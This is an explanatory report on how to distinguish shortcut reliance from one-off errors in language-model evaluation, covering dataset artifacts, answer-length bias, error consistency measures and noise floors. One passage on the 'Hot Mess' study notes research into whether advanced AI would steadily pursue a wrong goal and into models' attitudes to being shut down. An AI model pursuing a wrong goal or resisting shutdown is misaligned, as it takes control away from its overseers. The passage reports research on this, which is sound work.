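# Shortcut reliance in language models: how to tell a recurring failure pattern from a one-off error

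## What is shortcut reliance?

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to an input. It shows shortcut reliance when its output depends, across many inputs, on a surface property unrelated to what the task should test. On a multiple-choice exam, for example, the model might pick the longest option because it is the longest. Such a model can score well without having the ability the exam is meant to measure. Its errors follow a rule, so they will recur on new inputs.

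The standard illustration of shortcut reliance is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in front of German audiences in the early 1900s. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked a question, and Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. In 1904, a commission of thirteen people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, looked for a trick and found none. For his 1907 study, *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst brought in other questioners, put blinders on the horse, and had people ask questions whose answers they did not know. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst found that the questioner's face and posture tensed as the taps neared the right number and relaxed at the last tap. Hans stopped tapping when he saw this change,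 which von Osten did not know he was signaling.

Hans answered correctly far too often for luck to explain it. He had always been able to see someone who knew the answer, so more questions of the usual kind would only have produced more right answers. Pfungst found the explanation by testing Hans when he could not see anyone who knew the answer.

### From the horse to the model

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected similar cases from machine learning and defined them all as shortcuts, which are "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks" but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. A decision rule here is whatever relation between input and output the model carries out.

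In their toy example, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. On pictures that broke the arrangement, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned position rather than shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on pictures from the same source can't show which rule the network learned, yet the usual practice in machine learning is to split one pool of data at random into a training part and a test part.

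*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "shortcut" to a correlation in the training data, while Geirhos and colleagues apply it to the model's decision rule. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. Here, a *cue* is a surface property of an input that anyone can check and that the intended task does not depend on. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses a cue in place of the intended solution. *Shortcut reliance* means that the model's output depends on the cue across many inputs, whether the resulting answers are right or wrong. Geirhos and colleagues' definition requires that a shortcut eventually fail. This one omits that requirement so that we can ask whether a model uses a cue before anyone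 has seen it cause a failure.

### Correlation, dependence, error

"The model exploits answer length" can mean any of three things, and discussions of shortcuts often slide from one to another.

- **The cue correlates with the right answer in the data.** This is a claim about a dataset. Anyone can check it by counting, without running a model at all. Such a correlation is a *dataset artifact*.
- **The model's output depends on the cue.** This is a claim about a model. The direct way to check it is to change the cue, leave the rest alone and see whether the output changes.
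- **The dependence causes errors.** This is a claim about a model and a particular set of inputs together, since the same dependence can be harmless on one set and ruinous on another.

Each can hold without the others. A dataset can contain an artifact that a model ignores, and there is evidence that this happens. A model that learned in training to pick long options can keep doing so on an exam that has no artifact because its author balanced the option lengths. And a dependence may cause no errors as long as the cue keeps pointing to the right answer, as it did for Hans while he could see von Osten.

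### Where artifacts come from

The best-documented artifacts are in data for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To build large NLI datasets, researchers showed premises to crowd workers and asked them to write, for each premise, one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined the hypotheses the workers wrote.

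One premise in the SNLI dataset describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on a loading dock. The neutral one is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for any of them. A worker can write such hypotheses quickly by removing detail for entailment, adding a purpose for neutral, and adding a "not" for contradiction. Workers who have to produce thousands of sentences fall back on these recipes, which create wording patterns that correlate with the labels. The instructions probably contributed, too. Their sample premise had two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest markers of entailment in the finished data. "Cat" became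 a marker of contradiction, probably because so many of the source photographs showed dogs. Length also correlated with the label. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly without seeing the premises that the hypotheses are meant to be judged against. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

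Hypotheses written by language models can have the same problem as those written by crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers achieve high accuracy on model-written hypotheses without seeing the premise. The old giveaways also persist in the old data, where *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds that a hypothesis-only model's top features for "contradiction" are still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

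To test whether models rely on these artifacts in the data, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into "Easy" examples, which the premise-blind classifier got right, and "Hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI systems scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on artifacts. That may well be correct, but the split alone does not establish it, since the Hard examples could also be harder for reasons unrelated to giveaway words.

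### Is every predictive word suspect?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that "amazing" in a film review is a giveaway, just as "nobody" is in a hypothesis. They hold that no single word should carry any information about the label in a task meant to require understanding of language, because meaning comes from words in combination. "Amazing" can appear under a negation, in a metaphor or in a sarcastic aside, so a competent reader does not decide whether a review is positive from that word alone. The paper calls a task a *competency problem* if all labels are equally probable given any one feature.

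They also offer a simple model of how artifacts arise. Suppose a word appears equally often in positive and negative reviews in an ideal pool, but the person collecting examples discards each negative review containing the word with probability r. For every positive review with the word, the collector then keeps 1 − r negative ones on average, so the positive share of reviews with the word is 1/(2 − r). That share is one half when r is 0, two thirds when r is 0.5, and 100% when r is 1. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the share and only makes the skew easier to detect.

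This leads to a statistical test for artifacts. If a word occurs n times, a share p̂ of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share to expect from an uninformative word, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

measures how far the word departs from uninformative. A large z can come from a strong skew or from a slight skew in a very common word. With two labels, a word that goes with one of them 52% of the time has a z of 0.4 after 100 occurrences and of 4 after 10,000. So the test catches some very dull words. In SNLI, "for" and "to" point towards neutral, "there" and "near" towards entailment.

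Gardner and colleagues tested trained models separately. They gave the models one-word inputs and compared the average probability of a label for the 50 words with the highest z for that label and the 50 with the lowest. For a model trained on SNLI, the gap was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, a far smaller dataset, the gap for entailment was 2.2 points. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and that a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

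The strongest objections to this argument concern how much a correlation can show. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines restaurant reviewers who like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Counting correlations would flag both words as possible shortcuts, though only "pizza" is irrelevant to the label. A feature can also matter without correlating with the label. If negated and plain sentences are perfectly balanced, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the label by itself, but changing either one still changes the right answer. Eisenstein concludes that picking out the correlations that matter requires knowledge of the task.

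*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes a related point about negation. If the "not" in "The differential will not grow" is blanked out, nobody can tell whether the sentence contradicts its premise, so even an ideal reader has to use that word. It would be a mistake to rely on the word alone and answer "contradiction" wherever it appears. A film director's name in a review is different because it should not affect whether the review is judged positive or negative.

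Dataset builders also cannot remove shortcuts simply by balancing the data. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example training set of four short reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, but a model can still memorise the pairs, learn that "very good" is positive, and then misclassify "not very good" as positive. If word pairs are balanced too, the same problem can occur with longer combinations. If every combination is balanced, no combination predicts the label, so the model has nothing to learn from the dataset.

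The competency criterion is therefore too broad to define a shortcut, but it works much better for listing possible shortcuts.

### Shortcut relative to what?

Gardner and colleagues concede that relying on the word "amazing" is useful if the goal is a program that sorts film reviews accurately, but that the word is misleading if the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment. The same behavior therefore counts as a shortcut under the second description of the task but not the first. Geirhos and colleagues likewise say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations about it.

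Those expectations differ. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers object to a correlation. In 44% of them, the objection was that the correlation would not hold on new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it could do social or ethical harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it (a paper could give several reasons). Sometimes all four objections apply, as with a pneumonia detection model that relied on a metal token technicians place in the corner of chest X-rays, which differs from hospital to hospital. But if an image classifier recognises animals by their fur instead of their shape, one can object that people mostly do not identify animals that way, but not that fur is irrelevant.

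Test designers often leave the intended task unclear. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Anyone who suspects a shortcut therefore has to write down the intended task first. For a multiple-choice exam, the task might be to choose the option whose content answers the question. Under that description, option length is a cue. If the exam is meant to test exam technique, however, choosing the longest option when stuck is a legitimate skill.

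### Right answers from a shortcut

Given a stated task and a cue, an example that contains the cue is *cue-aligned* if following the cue gives the right answer and *cue-conflicting* if following it gives a wrong one.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, produced both kinds from the same questions. They took questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style multiple-choice questions, and had a model lengthen answer options without adding hints. A manual check of 100 rewritten examples found one whose meaning had changed. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, scored 60.3% on the original questions, 89.0% when the right option was longer, and 36.3% when one wrong option was longer. The scores of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o moved in the same directions but far less, from 85.2% on the original questions to 89.7% with the right option longer and 83.3% with one wrong option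 longer.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) reports a similar test of models that answer questions about images. Shown photographs of birds and four short descriptions, GPT-4o chose the right description 62.8% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 45.2% when only the wrong descriptions were long and rose to 92.8% when only the right one was long, although some of that gain may be due to content, since the long descriptions also mentioned more of the bird's features. The effect of long wrong descriptions is less clear for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it depends on the baseline. The model scored 54.5% when only the wrong descriptions were long, the same as when all four were short but lower than the 65.3% it scored when all four were long. When only the right description was long, it scored 80.0%.

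A model's total score on a dataset with such a cue thus depends partly on the mix of cue-aligned and cue-conflicting questions. If the model relies on the cue, its score will overstate its ability when most questions are cue-aligned and understate it when most are cue-conflicting. Reading through the errors doesn't reveal the questions the model got right by relying on the cue, because those answers look like any other right answers.

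Suppose, as an invented example, that a language model sits an exam of 800 questions with four options each. A reviewer notices that the model missed one question and that it chose the longest option. The intended task is to choose the option whose content answers the question, and the suspected cue is that one option is clearly the longest. The cue is present in 400 questions and absent from the other 400. Where it is present, the longest option is right in 160 questions (the cue-aligned questions) and wrong in 240 (the cue-conflicting questions). The missed question is one of the 240.

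If length had nothing to do with correctness, the longest option would be right in about 100 of those 400 questions. It is right in 160, or 40%, and the formula of Gardner and colleagues, with p₀ at one quarter, gives a z of about 6.9. So the invented exam clearly contains an artifact. A model that always picked the longest option would do better than blind guessing but still get 240 of the 400 wrong. These counts describe only the exam, and the only evidence about the model so far is one wrong answer.

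## When is an error part of a pattern and not a one-off?

In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a program of the same name that writes test questions to search for a language model's weaknesses. They call a single input on which the model's output is wrong a *failure case*. The wrong answer in the invented exam is an example. They say that most automated testing only collects failure cases. They look for *failure modes*, which they define as recurring, structured sets of failure cases with a common error mechanism or underlying cause. A failure mode concerns "how the model fails rather than merely what the input is about".

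Errors on different topics can be part of the same pattern if they have the same cause. For example, a model might get a chemistry question and a history question wrong because it chose the longest option both times for its length. Three wrong answers to chemistry questions have only their topic in common if the model slipped in its arithmetic on one, misread another and lacked a fact for the third.

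People can't observe the mechanism behind a failure directly, so they group failures that look alike. Huang and colleagues do this too, and they acknowledge that a group may mix several mechanisms or reflect a spurious correlation. This report therefore calls a group a *failure pattern* only if its shared cause also produces failures on new inputs. A failure pattern is still only part of shortcut reliance, because it leaves out the cue-aligned questions, where the shortcut leads to the right answer.

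### Asking again, rewording, and asking something else

To check whether the error recurs, the reviewer of the invented exam can ask the model the same question again word for word, reword the question, or see whether the model picks the longest option on other questions where that option is wrong. Only the last check tests for a pattern across the exam. The other two take less work, but it is easy to mistake their results for an answer about whether there is such a pattern.

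A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks each next piece of text at random, according to a set of probabilities. Rewording the question tends to change the answer more often than repeating it does. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models about 400 questions from three benchmarks, each in seven wordings with the same meaning, and sampled five answers to every wording. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions, two answers from the small open model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Correctness varied more between wordings than between repeated samples in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the remaining one, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so correctness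 could rarely differ between answers.

Switching off the random draw does not remove all variation. When Faghih and colleagues had the models always take the most probable next piece of text, repeated runs of the same wording still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, because the software that runs the models is not perfectly repeatable. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity to wording in multiple-choice tests. Given a question and five paraphrases of it, models chose the same option all six times for roughly 70% to 85% of questions, on average.

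The single mistake that prompts an investigation may be an answer the model rarely gives. Faghih and colleagues compared models' results on the original wording of benchmark questions with their results on rewordings. For the median model, the result on the original wording differed from the result on most rewordings for 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark.

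Before building any theory on an error, a reviewer should resample and reword the question to rule out a fluke of sampling or wording. An error that persists may still come from something peculiar to that question, such as an obscure fact or a mistake in the answer key, which is present in every repetition. Twenty wrong samples of one question therefore count as one question in any claim about the exam. Rewording the question without changing the options also keeps the longest option the longest, so the error would persist whether the model chose by length or didn't know the answer.

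A steady overall score doesn't show that a model makes the same errors each time. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports that a model's score varied by between 0.2 and 1.6 percentage points across repeated runs of a test on Scrum, a method of managing software projects. The paper rightly says that a model can behave consistently and still be systematically wrong in specific cases. It also cites the small variation as a sign that the error patterns it found are unlikely to be flukes of individual runs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can get the same total twice while missing different questions.

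### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure how consistent a model's errors are when it faces the same question many times. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, but the measure applies to any repeated test with a known right answer. It starts from a standard decomposition in statistics:

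error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the spread of the individual answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, which for a set of questions is

error-incoherence = (sum of the variances) / (sum of the errors).

A value of 0 means the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A value near 1 means its average answer is close to right and its errors are departures from that average.

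The Brier version of the measure, named after a score for probability forecasts, treats each multiple-choice answer as a list of numbers so that answers can be averaged. The list has a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other. The error of one answer is the sum of the squared differences between its list and the list for the right option. It is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

Suppose the reviewer asks the model two questions from the invented exam, 20 times each, and the model answers each correctly only twice. On the question that started the inquiry, the model picks the longest option all 18 other times. On the second question, its 18 wrong answers are split evenly among the three wrong options.

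| | All 18 errors on the longest option | Errors split 6, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer (right option first) | 0.1, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Error | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Bias² | 1.62 | 1.08 |
| Variance | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The model is wrong 90% of the time on both questions, so the error is the same in both columns. For the first question, bias² is 0.9² + 0.9² because the average is 0.9 too low on the right option and 0.9 too high on the longest one. For the second, bias² is 0.9² + 3 × 0.3². The rest of the error is variance.

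The value is only 0.40 even though the errors show no preference among the wrong options. A model that guessed blindly among four options would also score low on this version, at 0.50, because its average answer is still far from the right one. Values near 1 come from questions that the model almost always gets right.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA, they presented each question ten times, each time after a different set of example questions, and sampled three answers per set. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. Other tasks included repairing real software (SWE-bench), where they recorded which automated tests each repair passed, and answering questions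 about the model's own attitudes to matters such as being shut down. They also trained small models to imitate a mathematical optimization procedure. Their main results use a formula based on the logarithms of probabilities instead of the Brier version, but the two gave similar results.

In all of these settings, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty could explain this trend by itself, since harder questions tend to need longer reasoning. So the researchers also split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors were markedly more incoherent in the half with longer reasoning.

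*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer reasoning goes with more scattered answers, but suggests that this could result from how the questions are built and not from the models. A short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a longer one can make a case for more of them. For a reviewer, the correlation matters more than its cause, because a mistake made after long reasoning is a poorer guide to what the model will answer next time.

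Other objections concern the name "coherence". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blogger writing as RobertM points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, and that the measure is only a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model fails. One of the researchers replied to the post, agreeing that the word had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. That term describes the measure fairly and makes its limits clearer.

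In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues sampled 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias did not change. Combining several answers can therefore remove scattered errors, but it would not help with a question on which the model nearly always picks the longest option.

### Why one question cannot settle it

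An error-incoherence of 0.10 doesn't establish that the model is using a shortcut. A fixed rule ought to produce the same mistake each time, but many other causes do too. The longest option might state a popular misconception that the model learned from its training text. The question might be ambiguous, or the answer key might be wrong and the model's repeated answer correct. Huang and colleagues warn that both problems can be mistaken for model failures. The model might also choose that option for its content, and choose it just as often if it were the shortest. All 18 wrong answers fit each of these explanations as well as they fit a preference for length.

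An error doesn't have to recur consistently to be part of a pattern either, because a shortcut may make it only slightly more likely. In another invented example, suppose a model would get each of 200 questions wrong 10% of the time if it ignored length, but it chooses a long wrong option often enough to raise this to 20%. A reviewer who asks one of these questions 20 times should expect about four wrong answers instead of two. She would see four or more about 13% of the time even without a shortcut, so she could conclude very little. If she asks each of the 200 questions once, she should expect about 40 errors instead of 20, which is much harder to explain by chance.

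Error-incoherence would not reveal this pull toward the longest option. If a model picks the right option 80% of the time and the longest option 20% of the time, the Brier version gives an error of 0.40. Variance accounts for 0.32 of that, so the incoherence is 0.80. If the same 20% of errors were spread evenly over three wrong options, the incoherence would be 0.87. Both values look like random failure, though in the first case every error goes to the longest option. Variance here only means that the answer changes between samples, and the chance of a particular wrong answer can still depend on a cue.

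Evidence of a pattern must come from many questions that share the cue but little else. To collect it, the reviewer has to define the cue in a way that applies to questions they have not yet looked at, and compare questions that have the cue with questions that lack it.

### How a stable score hides changing answers

Comparisons of this kind must account for the fact that answers also change for no relevant reason. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured how much this happens. They made up a vocabulary of 10,000 random letter strings, such as "cfkywa" and "dhnypju", and removed any that were too common in English. They used these strings to build ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one) and placed them in front of benchmark questions. The strings contain no information about the questions, so an ideal model would ignore them.

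The questions came from four benchmarks. There were 500 each from MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult expert questions), and SimpleQA Verified (questions with short factual answers), plus 190 from GPQA. Eight models answered each question 20 times without pseudo-words and 20 times with them, twice for each context. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to its lowest level.

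For each question i, they calculated the change Δᵢ, which is the model's accuracy with the pseudo-words minus its accuracy without them. The average of all the Δᵢ is the change in the overall score. They then defined two further measures:

- *Instability* is the average of |Δᵢ|, the size of the change regardless of its direction.
- *Worst-tail degradation* is the average drop in accuracy among the 10% of questions that suffered most.

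The change in the score is therefore the gains minus the losses, while instability is the gains plus the losses. If accuracy rises by 40 points on a tenth of the questions and falls by 40 points on another tenth, the score does not change, but instability is 8 points and worst-tail degradation is 40 points.

Both measures are above zero even if the pseudo-words have no effect. When a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 20 answers will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average by chance. Instability counts every such difference as a change, and chance inflates worst-tail degradation further because that measure selects the questions whose accuracy happened to fall most. The *noise floor* is the amount of change that repeated sampling produces when nothing relevant has been altered.

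Zhang and colleagues estimated how much difference chance alone would produce with a bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the data already collected. For each question, they drew one mock "without" batch and ten mock "with" batches, all from the answers the model had given without pseudo-words, so any difference between the batches had to be chance. They calculated both measures on the mock data, repeated this 1,000 times, and subtracted the averages from the real results.

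The correction is large. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the observed worst-tail degradation was 36.8 points and the noise floor was 10.6, so the corrected degradation was 26.2. The noise floor is the drop found in the worst tenth of questions when two batches of answers are compared under identical conditions. For the open model gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, 5.3 of the 6.6 points of observed instability were noise. As a second check, the researchers used half of the samples to select the worst-hit questions and the other half to measure the drop. This gave 29.0 points for GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, close to the corrected 26.2.

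These are the results on MMLU-Pro after subtracting the noise floor, with accuracy in percent and the rest in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy without pseudo-words | Change in score | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
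| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of answers changing while the overall score stayed the same. Its accuracy fell by nearly 20 points on the worst-hit 10% of questions. For all the models, accuracy barely changed on most questions. The 10% of questions with the largest gains and the 10% with the largest drops accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

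On the other three benchmarks, GPT-5.5 remained the steadiest model overall, with instability of at most 4.9 points and worst-tail degradation of at most 12.2. Mistral Large 3 had the largest drops, at 53.2 points on GPQA and 51.6 on SimpleQA. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability, 13.6 points on GPQA, but mostly because its score there rose by 8.5 points with the meaningless strings in front. Low figures on Humanity's Last Exam are weaker evidence of stability, since a model like GPT-4.1, which gets 3.8% of the questions right, has little accuracy to lose.

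When asked who came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League, GPT-5.4 correctly answered Liverpool, but it answered Napoli when the pseudo-words were added. In another case, adding the pseudo-words changed a wrong answer to a right one. The question asked for the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss on a saw, and the model stopped wrongly including overhead costs. The researchers had another model classify the errors behind GPT-5.4's larger changes. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of the newly introduced errors were mistakes in calculation or in choosing the final option, and on SimpleQA nearly all were wrong facts.

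### Different models, different questions

If certain questions were fragile in themselves, the same ones should cause errors in several models. Zhang and colleagues found almost no sign of this. When they correlated the changes Δᵢ across questions for each pair of models, the average correlation was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. They also compared the models' lists of the 10% worst-hit questions. On MMLU-Pro, 9% of the questions on either of two models' lists were on both, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

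Noise can hide a real correlation, so the researchers checked how consistent each model's changes were. They randomly split a model's samples into two halves, calculated the changes in each half, and correlated the results. On MMLU-Pro, this correlation averaged 0.73, which is high enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. Which questions a model is unstable on therefore depends largely on the model.

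In the same study, three models were asked to flag ambiguous questions, but ambiguity did not predict the size or direction of the changes in accuracy. A model's uncertainty, meaning how evenly its answers without pseudo-words split between right and wrong, modestly predicted the size of the changes (a correlation of 0.21) but not their direction.

Which questions are affected also depends on the kind and amount of irrelevant text. Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had some effect on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.4, the questions affected by ten tokens were similar to those affected by 100 (a correlation of 0.59) but almost unrelated to those affected by 10,000 (0.08). Random web pages and unrelated earlier questions also changed answers, and the sets of questions they affected partly overlapped. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and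 its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.4, though some questions were still badly affected at a high reasoning setting.

Training a model to perform better does not reliably reduce its reliance on shortcuts. In the open model Olmo 3, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, sensitivity to pseudo-words appeared as the model's ability grew. This sensitivity rose further when the developers trained the model on example responses and then on preferences between responses.

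These results make a changed answer, by itself, weak evidence of a shortcut. Suppose the reviewer of the invented exam shortens the longest option in the missed question, asks again, and gets the right answer. She may have removed the cue that misled the model, but she may also have got a different random draw, or made a change where any other edit would also have changed the answer. Meaningless strings that did not point to any option turned many wrong answers into right ones.

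The lack of overlap between models does not rule out shortcuts, since each model could have its own. Unlike general instability, a shortcut changes answers in a predictable direction. If the model relies on length, making an option longer should draw answers towards that option on many questions, by more than the noise floor. An unstable model without any shortcut would produce changes in either direction, on questions with no common property.

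## How is one suspicious case turned into a hypothesis that can be counted?

"It seems to have picked the longest option" describes one answer. To count how often this happens, the reviewer needs a rule that sorts every question in the exam by whether it has the cue. The rule must specify whether length means characters, words or tokens. It must also specify how much longer the option has to be, because an option that is one letter longer than the rest is only technically the longest. Suppose the reviewer of the invented exam counts an option as clearly the longest if it has at least 20% more characters than the second longest. Under this rule, 400 of the 800 questions have the cue.

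The rule depends only on the options, not on what the model answered or whether it was right, so the reviewer can apply it unchanged to another model or another exam.

Descriptions of errors in ordinary language can be unreliable because people interpret them differently. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) gave researchers the same description of an error type from a published analysis and asked them to find the matching errors. The researchers were all experts in the task, which was answering questions about a passage of text, but the share of all errors that each matched to the description ranged from 13.8% to 45.2%.

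Wu and colleagues looked at ten papers that analysed errors by hand. Each paper examined 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. Errudite, the tool they built in response, has a small query language for describing examples. A user has to write "longer than 20 tokens" where a paper might have said "long". The tool then finds every matching example in the dataset, including those the model got right.

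### Code, a language model, or people

A few lines of code are the obvious way to measure option length, since they need almost no computing power and give the same result every time. Code does badly when the property depends on meaning. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) searched for the word "location" to find texts about a hotel's location, and found only 5.9% of them. They then read 30% of the relevant texts and added terms such as "far from", "neighborhood" and "near". The longer search found 65%, but that overstates how well it would do on unread texts, because they had chosen the terms by reading some of the texts they were searching. Code can also mark too much, since a search for "near" will match "nearly" unless someone excludes it.

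Yang and colleagues propose having a language model apply a written definition instead. Their program, SemSlicer, turns a keyword or description into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is related to Muslims. It can have a strong model answer the question for eight sample texts, then give those answers as examples to a smaller, cheaper model that labels the whole dataset. A person can edit the question along the way.

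SemSlicer was tested on 26 groups of texts that already had labels. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked examples that have the property) and recall (the share of examples with the property that the rule marks). The best setup, in which a person helped with the wording, had an average F1 of 75.9%, and the best fully automatic one had 71.6%. Scores varied widely between groups. With the best setup, F1 was 96.5% for texts about trans people in a hate speech test suite and 10.9% for online comments that refer to men.

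Some of SemSlicer's apparent mistakes were probably correct labels. Yang and colleagues inspected 40 texts that SemSlicer had marked and the human annotators had not, all from groups with low precision, and judged that 24 of them belonged in those groups. The annotators had missed indirect references, such as "scripture" in a comment about Christianity. Human labels are therefore fallible, and they are also expensive. Yang and colleagues estimate that having crowd workers label 6,000 comments for one property would cost $432, compared with $0.26 to $1.70 for the automatic versions of SemSlicer and up to $9.56 with a person's help.

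People still have to decide what the property is. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained gendered pronouns. After reading them, the researcher realised that the property they cared about was an imbalance of power, and changed the definition. Revising the definition is useful, but it should happen before anyone compares the model's error rates. Otherwise it is easy to keep adjusting the definition until it covers the errors.

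To check a rule, someone should label a random sample of the examples it marked and another of those it didn't. The first sample gives the rule's precision, and the second is the only way to see what the rule misses. For example, if a rule marks 100 of 6,000 texts and 90 of them are right, but 2% of the other 5,900 also have the property, the rule has missed 118 texts and its recall is 43%. A sample of 50 unmarked texts would contain about one of the missed texts, so the second sample has to be large for rare properties.

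How much labelling mistakes matter depends on whether they are related to the model's errors. Unrelated mistakes mostly make the measured difference smaller. Suppose a model errs on 60% of the questions that have a cue and 30% of those that don't. If a fifth of the questions labelled as having the cue don't have it, the error rate among the labelled questions drops to 54%. Yang and colleagues found that this effect is often tolerable. By the existing labels, the models they tested did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 groups. SemSlicer's automatic labels identified all seven, with one false alarm, even though its F1 for two of them was only a little above 40%.

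Labelling mistakes that are related to the model's errors are more dangerous because they can create the appearance of a pattern where none exists. A labeller who knows which questions the model got wrong may look harder for the cue in those questions. Labellers, whether people or models, should not see the tested model's answers.

### Why the successes have to be in the count

A *slice* is the set of all examples in a dataset that have a stated property, including those the model gets right. A collection of errors that share a property is not a slice and can be misleading.

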